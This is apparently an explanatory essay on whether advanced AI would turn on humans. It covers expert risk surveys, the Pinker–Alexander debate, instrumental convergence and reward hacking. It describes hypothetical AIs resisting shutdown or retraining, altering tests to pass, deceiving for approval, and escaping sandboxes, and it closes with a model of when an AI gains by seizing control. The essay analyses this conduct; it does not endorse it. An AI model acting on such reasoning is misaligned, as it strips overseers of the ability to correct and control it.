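# Would advanced AI harm humans out of hostility, and must AI and human interests conflict?

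## What is being asked: hostility, indifference and conflicting interests

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require thought when people do them. During the 2020s, AI systems went from answering questions to working on their own for hours at a time, writing software, searching the web and running experiments. Developers train a system by adjusting a very large network of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing out its aims line by line. Nobody can yet reliably tell from the finished network what aims, if any, it acquired in training. Several companies are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether such a system would turn on the people who made it.

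The phrase "turn on" covers three questions that people often treat as one: whether an AI would want humans to be harmed, whether its goals would conflict with human goals, and whether such a conflict would end in harm. Several of the most worried researchers answer no to the first and yes to the other two. It is also possible to expect conflict without harm, as most people would from two bakers competing on the same street.

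In this debate, an AI "wants" an outcome, or has it as a "goal", if it reliably picks actions that bring the outcome about and changes course when something gets in the way. A chess program wants to win in this sense. None of the three questions depends on whether a machine feels anything.

### The builder and the ants

Suppose a builder destroys an ants' nest.

Hostility means wanting another party to be harmed for its own sake, as in hatred, revenge or a wish to dominate. Suppose ants stung a man last summer, and he now pours boiling water on their nest, even though it is at the far end of his plot, where he doesn't plan to build anything. He would have been disappointed if the ants had moved away overnight, because he wanted to harm them.

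If the nest is where the foundations have to go, the builder digs it out. He would have been glad to find it empty, since that would have saved him the trouble. This is harm as a means, done because it helps to reach some other goal. For an AI, that goal might be avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

Indifference means giving no weight to another party's welfare, so that harm to it counts neither for nor against an action. A man who drives a digger through an ants' nest without noticing it is often called indifferent, but someone fond of ants could make the same mistake. If he is told about the nest beforehand, shrugs and starts digging, he is indifferent. The distinction matters for AI because a superintelligence would be very unlikely to overlook eight billion people, but it might know about them and still give their welfare no weight.

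The physicist Stephen Hawking made this comparison in 2015 with a hydroelectric dam instead of the house. Sam Altman, now chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote about a similar danger, an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

An agent can harm others as a means to its goal without being indifferent to them. A builder may regret digging out a nest but do it anyway because he cares more about the house. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects even a very benevolent superintelligence to push humans aside if it could not otherwise carry out its task.

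Two parties have a conflict of interests when one getting more of what it wants leaves the other with less. The builder who needs to lay foundations has such a conflict with the ants over a few square metres of ground. The spiteful builder's only conflict with them comes from his spite. A conflict does not determine the outcome, since the builder could move the house or the nest, or a law could protect the nest. The ants cannot bring about any of these outcomes, because they have nothing to offer the builder and no way to threaten him. Humans differ from the ants because they can, at least for now, both offer an AI something and threaten it, and because they help design it.

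Alignment concerns that last difference. An AI is aligned when its goals match what humans want from it, and misaligned when they do not. A misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe without malice. In Ma's report, Hinton gives the example of an AI whose task is to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A more intelligent one would see that people asked for less carbon dioxide in order to have a better world to live in.

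Alignment does not rule out harm either, because humans do not all want the same things. An AI that does exactly what a murderous ruler asks is aligned with him. The hostility in that case is the ruler's, which is a different problem from an AI that turns against its makers, though news stories often cover the two together.

### From R.U.R. to Skynet

People commonly picture dangerous AI as hostile, and this picture is older than the computer. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), short for Rossum's Universal Robots, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Čapek's robots are workers of artificial flesh, made cheaply in a factory and sold by the thousand. They revolt and kill every human except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. One robot, Radius, declares that he wants no master and wishes to be master over people. He comes to want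 this after a scientist at the factory alters some of the robots to make them more like human beings, a change that leads to the revolt.

In later fiction, machines still revolt, but their motives vary. The computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) hates humanity and keeps five people alive to torture them. HAL 9000, in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills astronauts to prevent them from disconnecting it. Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films (from 1984), attacks when its operators try to shut it down, though most viewers probably remember it as simply evil.

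These images still shape how researchers talk about AI. One respondent to a large survey of the field was worried about people using far more stupid systems for their own benefit, not about a HAL or a Skynet. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), and thinks it very harmful that such talk has become the dominant discourse. He may be right about the harm. But the fear's origin in the theatre is not evidence about whether it is true, and the most fearful researchers mostly do not have Čapek's plot in mind.

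### Informed opinion in late 2026

Two events sharpened the argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that act by themselves over many steps) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, then said the company was "trying its best" but put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated the chance of extinction to be at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high".

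Such numbers bear only on the third question, whether harm results, and only on its most extreme form. Two forecasters could give the same number while disagreeing about how likely a conflict is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose one thinks there is a 50% chance that a powerful AI with goals that conflict with ours will exist within the decade, and a 20% chance that such a conflict would end in extinction. The other puts these chances at 12.5% and 80%. Both arrive at 10%, and neither estimate requires a view on whether the AI would hate us.

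Paul Christiano helped develop the now standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he discussed a different outcome, takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, whether or not people die. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk" of this within three years. Christiano called it "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%.

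Christiano's roughly even odds were for an AI takeover, not for extinction. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the change or soon after, and he called a takeover terrible even if nobody died, because it would end human self-determination. His estimate bears on the second and third questions together, because it concerns systems that pursue their own goals against people who would like to stop them and can't. The only hint on the first question is his use of the word "accident" when he told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

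Yann LeCun is at the other end of the range. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and used to be chief AI scientist at Meta. The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, combines two remarks that the article reports separately. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His "zero concerns" are about the recent incidents, including the Hugging Face hack, which he blames on bad design and poor oversight. His first remark is a flat no to the third question. His second is relevant to conflicting goals, because he holds that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If so, their behaviour is not evidence that their goals conflict with their makers'. Jordan disputes a premise of all three questions, since if superintelligence is fiction, there is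 no superintelligent party for anyone to be in conflict with.

### What surveys of researchers measure

Individuals who speak to the press are not a representative sample. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that, in the newest survey of AI researchers, more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can hold this policy preference because they fear for jobs or fear criminals with better tools, so by itself it does not bear on any of the three questions.

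The usual source for a probability is still a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) uses it as the human benchmark. The organisers asked about the risk in several ways, and the best-known question was how likely progress in AI was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to this question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

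The wording behind the 5% figure includes disempowerment as well as extinction and sets no deadline. Hubinger counted only deaths within ten years, so comparing the two figures does not show that he is twice as worried as the typical researcher.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part. He objected that many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will one day exist. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sets out his case. It has force against the questions that contain this assumption, but the one above does not, and a researcher who thinks such machines impossible could answer zero. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead researcher, responds to critics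 more generally and argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

The answer depends at least as much on who is asked as on the wording. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put an adapted version of the question to their audience before the event began, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are not typical. The November 2026 paper put the question to 241 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and reports a figure of 10%. The models learned from what humans have written on the subject, so this figure at best reflects human opinion. The study's follow-up is more useful. Each model had to choose the most likely cause from a list of four, and loss of control over AI was only one of them, since extinction "from AI" can also come about in ways that have nothing to do with an AI's goals.

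An open-ended question gets very different answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 replies by hand. Malicious use by people was the most common worry, at 10.6%, while alignment and control came up in 4.0% of replies and existential risk in 3.4%. Karanam takes this as a corrective to the headlines, which it is if they suggest that researchers think about little else. But the result is compatible with the 5% median, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at one in twenty and still worry most about misinformation because it is already here.

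Two studies from mid-2026 used panels of experts and lower thresholds of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June, that asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Most of the disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will advance. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The sources that forecasters most often named were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Faulty software in a power grid, for example, can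 cause such harm without having any goals that conflict with people's.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The number is less alarming given how broadly "catastrophic" is defined. According to the University of Queensland (2026), more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights would each count. The 24 risks include AI systems that pursue unintended goals, as well as fraud and loss of privacy.

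None of these figures is an estimate of AI hostility. The closest is the figure on worry about malicious use, which concerns people using AI to do harm.

### The views in dispute

People take several positions on these three questions. Some think that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, so a machine could be far cleverer than any human and have no more desire to rule than a calculator has. Others agree, but argue that an AI pursuing its own goals could still harm people as a means or a side effect. A third group expects a few AIs to be harmful, but thinks the other AIs and the people who use them will keep those few in check. A fourth sees AI as humanity's offspring and expects it to treat people roughly as grown children treat their parents. A fifth argues that because war is wasteful, even an AI that cared nothing for humans would do better by trading with them.

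## The view that intelligence brings no wish to dominate

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has argued for more than a decade that ambition, revenge and the wish to rule are not part of intelligence, though they are common enough among clever people to be mistaken for part of it. Michael Shermer, in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes Pinker's 2015 answer to the website Edge. Visions of AI doom, Pinker wrote, "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He thought it equally possible that AI would develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocents or dominate anyone.

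He argued in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, which is different from wanting anything in particular. Human intelligence came from natural selection, in which those who beat their rivals and gathered resources tended to leave more children. In people, therefore, reasoning comes with a desire for status and possessions. A machine designed by engineers does not evolve through that competition.

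Pinker cites women as an example of high intelligence without megalomania. The example shows that intelligence can exist without a wish to dominate, which is all he strictly needs, but it is weaker evidence that intelligent agents without that wish will be peaceful. The economists Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish compared European rulers from 1480 to 1913 and found that queens were more likely to be at war than kings, partly because rivals attacked unmarried queens more often than unmarried kings. A ruler's situation could lead to war whatever her temperament.

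### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the biological case for this view in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others without making it want to dominate them. Natural selection gave even the simplest animals a survival instinct. AI never went through that process, so its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

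LeCun and Zador suggest that humans might associate intelligence with cooperation rather than dominance if we had descended from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close groups with no clear hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone. Females do not seek dominance, though competing males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador conclude that the pursuit of dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

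Comparing the sexes within a species is a sensible way to test whether intelligence explains the appetite for rank. Male and female elephants are about equally clever as far as anyone knows, so a difference in their appetite for rank must come from something else. Testosterone is a less convincing explanation, because females rank one another too. Among female African savanna elephants, rank depends largely on age, and a matriarch leads the family. Female paper wasps, with brains about the size of a pinhead, fight for rank, and the winner lays most of the eggs. Because the wasps have so little intelligence, they support LeCun and Zador's view that it is not the source of a wish to dominate, but they also suggest that an appetite for rank appears wherever competing for rank brings an advantage. If so, an AI's lack of hormones tells us very little about whether it would seek to dominate, and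 it matters more whether its training ever rewards such competition.

LeCun and Zador also cite Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm humans, as a sign that people can choose a machine's goals. Asimov was less confident, and in his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that obey the law quietly come to run the world economy for humanity's good and push aside the people who object.

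### The argument in steps

Put together, the case that Pinker, LeCun and Zador make runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals, and it does not supply any goal.
2. Animals, humans included, want to survive and dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who did.
3. Natural selection did not shape AI.
4. So an AI will not want to survive or dominate unless people build that wish into it.
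5. An AI without that wish has no motive to harm people or take control from them.
6. So AI will not turn on people of its own accord.

The first three steps are fairly safe to accept, and many of the most worried researchers accept the first. The fourth follows only if natural selection and deliberate design are the sole sources of a wish to dominate. The fifth is a separate assumption, which Pinker, LeCun and Zador seldom state.

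Even if AI has no wish to dominate, people could still order it to do harm. LeCun and Zador think armies will almost certainly turn AI into a weapon. In the worst case they imagine, superintelligent robots fight a third world war under human command.

### Pinker and Alexander in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, publicly challenged Pinker to debate the argument. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), partly because such debates "engage the psychology of dominance". He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous.

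Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He began with Pinker's claim that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity, rising from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

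Alexander answers that he needs no theory of intelligence. GPT-6, one of OpenAI's models, is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will surpass humans. Progress will level off eventually, but he sees no good reason to expect that just short of the human level.

By Alexander's account, Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 the best models could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there, and Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing in such ways. GPT-4 answered correctly. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. An unreleased OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes,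 a famous problem about fluid flow.

Finally, Alexander argues that abilities do rise together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, other primates and birds. Among AI models, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training.

Alexander has the stronger argument about capability. Pinker is right that even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, but Alexander only needs a machine that outdoes people, not one that knows everything. This has no bearing on motive, because a model could get better at translation, sonnets and forecasting while its goals stayed the same, as Pinker's first step would lead one to expect. But Pinker can no longer also rely on the hope that no machine will ever be capable enough for its motives to matter.

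The two men do differ about motives. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins (2026) judges their quarrel in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and credits Alexander with the belief that a machine can have goals beyond those its builders intended, which contradicts the fourth step.

### Motives without a drive

The scenarios Pinker attacks mostly involve no lust for power. His letter singles out the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses human bodies as raw material. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), his much longer reply of 23 November, opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write. In it, an AI named Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It eventually finds the remaining humans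 "too much of an impediment" and kills them with biological weapons in mid-2030.

In both stories, the AI harms people as a means to another goal, and it would have been just as content with a planet that had no people on it. The stories may still be far-fetched, but they don't depend on machines having a male primate's psychology. Pinker makes a better objection to the paperclip story in *Enlightenment Now*, where he argues that a machine brilliant enough to take the world apart would hardly be so stupid as to misunderstand what its makers wanted. That objection applies to an AI that misreads its instructions, but not to one that reads them correctly and has acquired some other goal in training.

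Geoffrey Hinton warned in September, according to Ma's report, that an AI may arrive at "subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody with bad intentions is involved. A subgoal is an aim that serves a further aim. For example, a chess program takes its opponent's pieces because this helps it win, although nobody gave it a desire to capture. Instrumental convergence is researchers' name for the claim that the same means, such as survival and resources, serve very different goals. When Pinker dismissed the idea of an "alpha-male lust for domination" in 2022, readers discussing *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* on the forum LessWrong complained that he seemed not to know about instrumental convergence.

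Shermer doubts that a machine could "want" anything without emotions, but a chess program pursues a win without them, and that is the only sense of wanting that matters here. He also quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who points out that an AI with wants could be influenced by reward and punishment, though this is reassuring only while people are able to punish it.

LeCun's remarks this autumn make the fifth step harder to defend. In his interview with Forlini, he blamed the Hugging Face hack on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments that were supposed to contain the agents. If he is also right that the agents only did as they were told, then systems with no desire for power broke into another company's computers in the course of an assigned task, which is a small-scale case of harm as a means. His remedy is better containment, which is necessary only if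 the systems have a motive to get out.

Speaking in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear because AI advances gradually, field by field. Neither reason involves evolution. The first will also no longer apply if AI becomes clever enough, whereas the 2019 argument was meant to hold at any level of intelligence.

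### Other ways to acquire a drive

LeCun and Zador wrote three years before ChatGPT was released. AI did not evolve as humans did, but today's language models begin by learning to predict text, most of it written by humans. To predict the next line of a jealous husband's letter, a model needs some internal pattern that captures what jealousy leads people to say and do. Developers then train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant, but the earlier patterns do not necessarily disappear, and an odd request or a flaw in the later training might bring them out.

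This route is possible but easy to overstate. A model that can write a villain's lines need not have a villain's aims, just as an actor who can play Iago need not want to harm his friends. Human writing is also full of affection and fairness, and people condemn murder in it far more often than they recommend it. Only experiments can show whether the hostile patterns ever affect what a model does, and researchers have begun to run them.

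A system can also learn to compete through reinforcement learning. It tries out actions, a program scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If beating an opponent scores well, the system learns to beat opponents.

Retaliation can arise in a similar way. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer to breed strategies for a repeated game in which two players can each cooperate or cheat. He began with random strategies, kept the ones that scored best against a fixed set of opponents, and recombined them over many generations. Most of the strategies that emerged resembled "tit for tat", which cooperates until the other player cheats and then cheats back. Nobody had programmed them to retaliate. This was not revenge in the full sense, because the strategies had no wish to see the other player suffer. But human revenge is often explained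 in much the same way, on the grounds that people who reliably hit back get cheated less often. Tit for tat also forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, so it is hardly a strategy of domination.

His programs went through artificial selection. AI companies also select models, keeping those that perform well and dropping the rest. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition between companies would favour AIs that are good at spreading and preserving themselves, whatever their designers intended.

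Selection can also produce tameness. In an experiment that began in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev bred foxes only from the tamest animals, and within ten generations some were seeking out people as dogs do. Companies that sell AI assistants have good reason to train them to be tame, while armies want systems that defeat an enemy. The fourth step therefore holds for some kinds of training and fails for others. Belyaev could see which foxes were tame, but a sufficiently capable AI might behave tamely only when it expects people to be watching.

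### Whether greater intelligence brings better morals

Some people go further and expect a superintelligence to be kinder than humans are. They argue that moral truths exist, that a good enough mind will discover them, and that anyone who really understands a moral truth is moved to act on it. Their view has some historical support. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that people found cruelty harder to justify as they became better at abstract reasoning. He borrowed the philosopher Peter Singer's image of reason as an escalator, which carries people further than they meant to go once they step on.

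This hope is hard to reconcile with the first step of the argument above, because if intelligence supplies no goals, it does not supply kindness either. Pinker can hold both views because the people he describes already had some sympathy for others, and reasoning extended it from family and neighbours to strangers. Reasoning could not do this for a machine that started with no sympathy.

Bostrom named the opposing claim the orthogonality thesis in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" here means that intelligence and goals can vary independently. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, since a very simple mind cannot have a goal that it is unable to represent. The thesis is very close to what Pinker, LeCun and Zador say about intelligence and goals. Pinker was already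 relying on something like it, although one of the LessWrong readers suggested that he had not read about it. He and Bostrom disagree about what an intelligent agent with an arbitrary goal would do.

David Hume made the classic philosophical argument that reason and goals are separate. He thought reason tells people what is true and how to get what they want, but cannot show that it is irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. History also offers evidence against any simple link between intellect and decency. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates. Someone who believes that reasoning leads to moral insight can reply that these men reasoned badly about morality, however well they reasoned about law. But no example could count against that theory if everyone who does evil is assumed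 to have reasoned badly.

Even a superintelligence with excellent morals might not side with humans, and in the resulting conflict of interests it would have the better moral case. For example, it might care greatly about the suffering of farm animals and close the farms against their owners' wishes, or conclude that the resources people use could support more beings, and happier ones.

Critics of the orthogonality thesis reply that it covers only which goals are possible, not which are likely. Developers train AI on human writing and reward behaviour that people approve of, rather than picking goals at random, and none of them is trying to build an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The reply is correct, because the thesis refutes the claim that high intelligence guarantees good behaviour but gives no reason to expect bad behaviour from any particular AI.

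A pessimist therefore needs a further claim about training. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes such a claim, that superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". Pinker objects that such arguments add "one dubious assumption after another" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). Each extra assumption does lower the probability of the whole argument, but that also applies to Pinker's argument, which depends on both its fourth and fifth steps.

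Pessimists usually support their claim by arguing that training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that wants people to be well and one that wants their approval would act alike through most of training. They would start to act differently once deceiving people became an easier way to win approval than helping them.

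## The view that AI could harm people without hating them

An AI that had learned to want people's approval might do nothing worse than flatter them. A pessimist who predicts catastrophe has to explain why such a system would try to gain control over people. The usual explanation, an example of instrumental convergence, is that control helps with almost any goal. Even an AI that wanted only approval could secure it by controlling the people who judge it. If this holds for most goals, people can predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing what it wants.

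### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for a 2008 conference. He calls the common means "drives" and defines them as tendencies that a system will have unless something counteracts them. His favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, because more computing power would improve its play and money would pay for chess tutors. It would even resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

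Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug the robot. This gives the robot a reason to stop him permanently, and nothing in its goal "gives a negative weight to murder". The robot does not hate him, and its goal would be served equally well if he moved away and forgot about it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis but disliked the word "drive". He points out that people with many different aims fill in tax returns to stay out of trouble, without having a drive to do it. An AI might likewise value its survival as a means to its goals. His list of common means also includes better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's final goals unchanged. He thinks keeping its goals may be more important than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when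 one copy stops running. By that reasoning, retraining a model threatens its goals more than switching off a single machine does.

The best-known line on the subject comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) quote it in *Why We Need Friendly AI*: the AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else". Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that an AI will do something because it could, in a passage known as the *Giant cheesecake fallacy*. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect one unless it has a motive to bake it. The same warning applies to anyone who argues that AI will kill people because it could. They also need to show a motive, and instrumental convergence is an attempt to do so.

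### Threats, resources and side effects

An AI could harm people without hating them if they obstructed its goals, if it had a use for their resources, or if its projects made the world unliveable as a side effect.

People are an obstacle to an AI if they can switch it off or change its goals. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch or even to kill anyone who might interfere. This incentive is strongest while people still have some power over the machine, but it may remain after they lose that power. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us* points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first.

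This kind of conflict could produce real hostility in one way. In his 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea that an AI might rewrite its own goals to value retribution, even when retaliating left it worse off, and then show others that it had done so to make its threats believable. Such an AI would want its attackers to suffer for its own satisfaction, even though it had adopted that goal as a deterrent.

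The argument from resources is that matter and energy are useful for nearly any goal. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi, which could always use another computer. *But why would the AI kill us* estimates, from memory, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. If that is right, an AI that burned every forest and animal on Earth would gain only the equivalent of ten days' sunlight, once. People's bodies would therefore be worth much less to an AI than their land, water and power stations, which it could take without attacking anyone, although people would starve. The post argues that an indifferent AI would still burn the forests as well as collect sunlight, provided that each yielded more energy than collecting it used. It therefore matters how much an AI would give up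 by sparing people.

An AI could harm people through side effects even if they posed no threat to it and had nothing it wanted. In the post's example, an AI surrounds the sun with solar collectors and the Earth freezes. A more ordinary example is waste heat, which all machinery gives off. If industry on Earth used about sixty times as much energy as people use today, its heat alone would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air since 1750. An AI that gave people's welfare no weight would have no reason to stop at that level.

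These motives would need different remedies. A promise never to interfere with an AI would remove its reason to treat people as a threat, if it believed the promise, but the factories would still heat the planet. An AI that cared about people only slightly might take easy precautions against overheating them and still refuse to let them switch it off.

Hinton's warning about subgoals is mostly about control. Ma quotes his prediction that an AI much smarter than people will often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done". An impatient parent ties a child's shoelaces for much the same reason, but the parent also wants the child to learn to do it one day. Hinton says that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not people's well-being.

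### How training could produce aims nobody chose

Hinton's remark assumes that an AI has the goal people gave it. But developers train a model to get a high score, which is only a stand-in for what they want.

Sometimes designers reward a system for the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simulated gardener that earned rewards for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go. Instead of stacking the bricks, it stood the red one on end and let it fall.

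A system can also learn the wrong goal even when it is trained on a good score. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys as a goal in themselves. When it was placed somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Nobody could have told the two goals apart during training, because both led the agent to pick up keys.

In his Toronto lecture, Christiano worried that far more capable systems might game the way they are graded. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and models are learning to exploit the difference. Suppose a model earns points whenever a program it was asked to repair passes a set of tests. It can repair the program or quietly alter the tests. If the people checking its work catch most but not all of the cheating, training reinforces undetected cheating as well as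 honest repairs. A model that came to care about the points themselves would have a reason to gain control of the tests, the checkers and the computers that record the result, since anyone who might correct its score would be a threat to it.

Omohundro discusses a chess robot with a similar flaw. If its goal is to increase the number stored in its win counter, it can raise the number directly and never play again. Even then it might not be harmless, because it would still need electricity and have a reason to stop people from resetting the counter.

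Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will get worse as AI systems become more advanced. His examples involve very simple agents, and he thinks a model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to mistake keys for chests. In a scenario of Russell's, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked whether it would do this. It refused and explained that the point of curing cancer was to save lives.

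His test is good evidence that a clumsy instruction no longer leads directly to Russell's disaster, because language models understand what people mean. It is weaker evidence against Christiano, who worries about a model that understands what people want but has learned to pursue the score anyway. A model's behavior when it has a real chance to cheat is also better evidence than its answer to a hypothetical question.

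### When seizing control would pay

Suppose training has produced an AI with its own goal and no concern for people. Whether it would gain by turning on them depends on what it has to lose. Saklakov (2026) presents a small model of this choice in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*.

The AI earns a reward r in each time step in which it is running, and r can stand for anything it wants, such as games won or digits of pi calculated. At each step, people shut it down for good with probability p. The AI also cares less about later rewards, by a factor γ (gamma) per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99% of the same reward now, and a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37%.

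If the AI keeps working under human control, it earns r now. It earns r in the next step only if it survives, so that reward is worth γ(1−p)r now, the one after that is worth γ²(1−p)²r, and so on. The total is r/(1−γ(1−p)).

If it seizes control instead, it pays a one-off cost C and earns nothing in that step. From then on it earns r in every step, and nobody can shut it down. That is worth −C + γr/(1−γ). Its gain from seizing control is the difference between the two:

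−C + γr/(1−γ) − r/(1−γ(1−p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, control is worth 99r to the AI and continued obedience is worth about 50.25r. Attacking therefore gains the AI about 48.75r − C, so it does better by attacking unless C is more than about 49 steps' worth of reward.

Less patient systems gain less from attacking. When p is 0.01 and an attack is free, attacking is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.91. An AI with γ = 0.9 that faces a 10% chance of shutdown at each step would give up at most 3.74 steps' reward to remove that risk. With γ = 0.5, an AI would not attack even if the attack were free and it faced a 50% chance of shutdown at each step.

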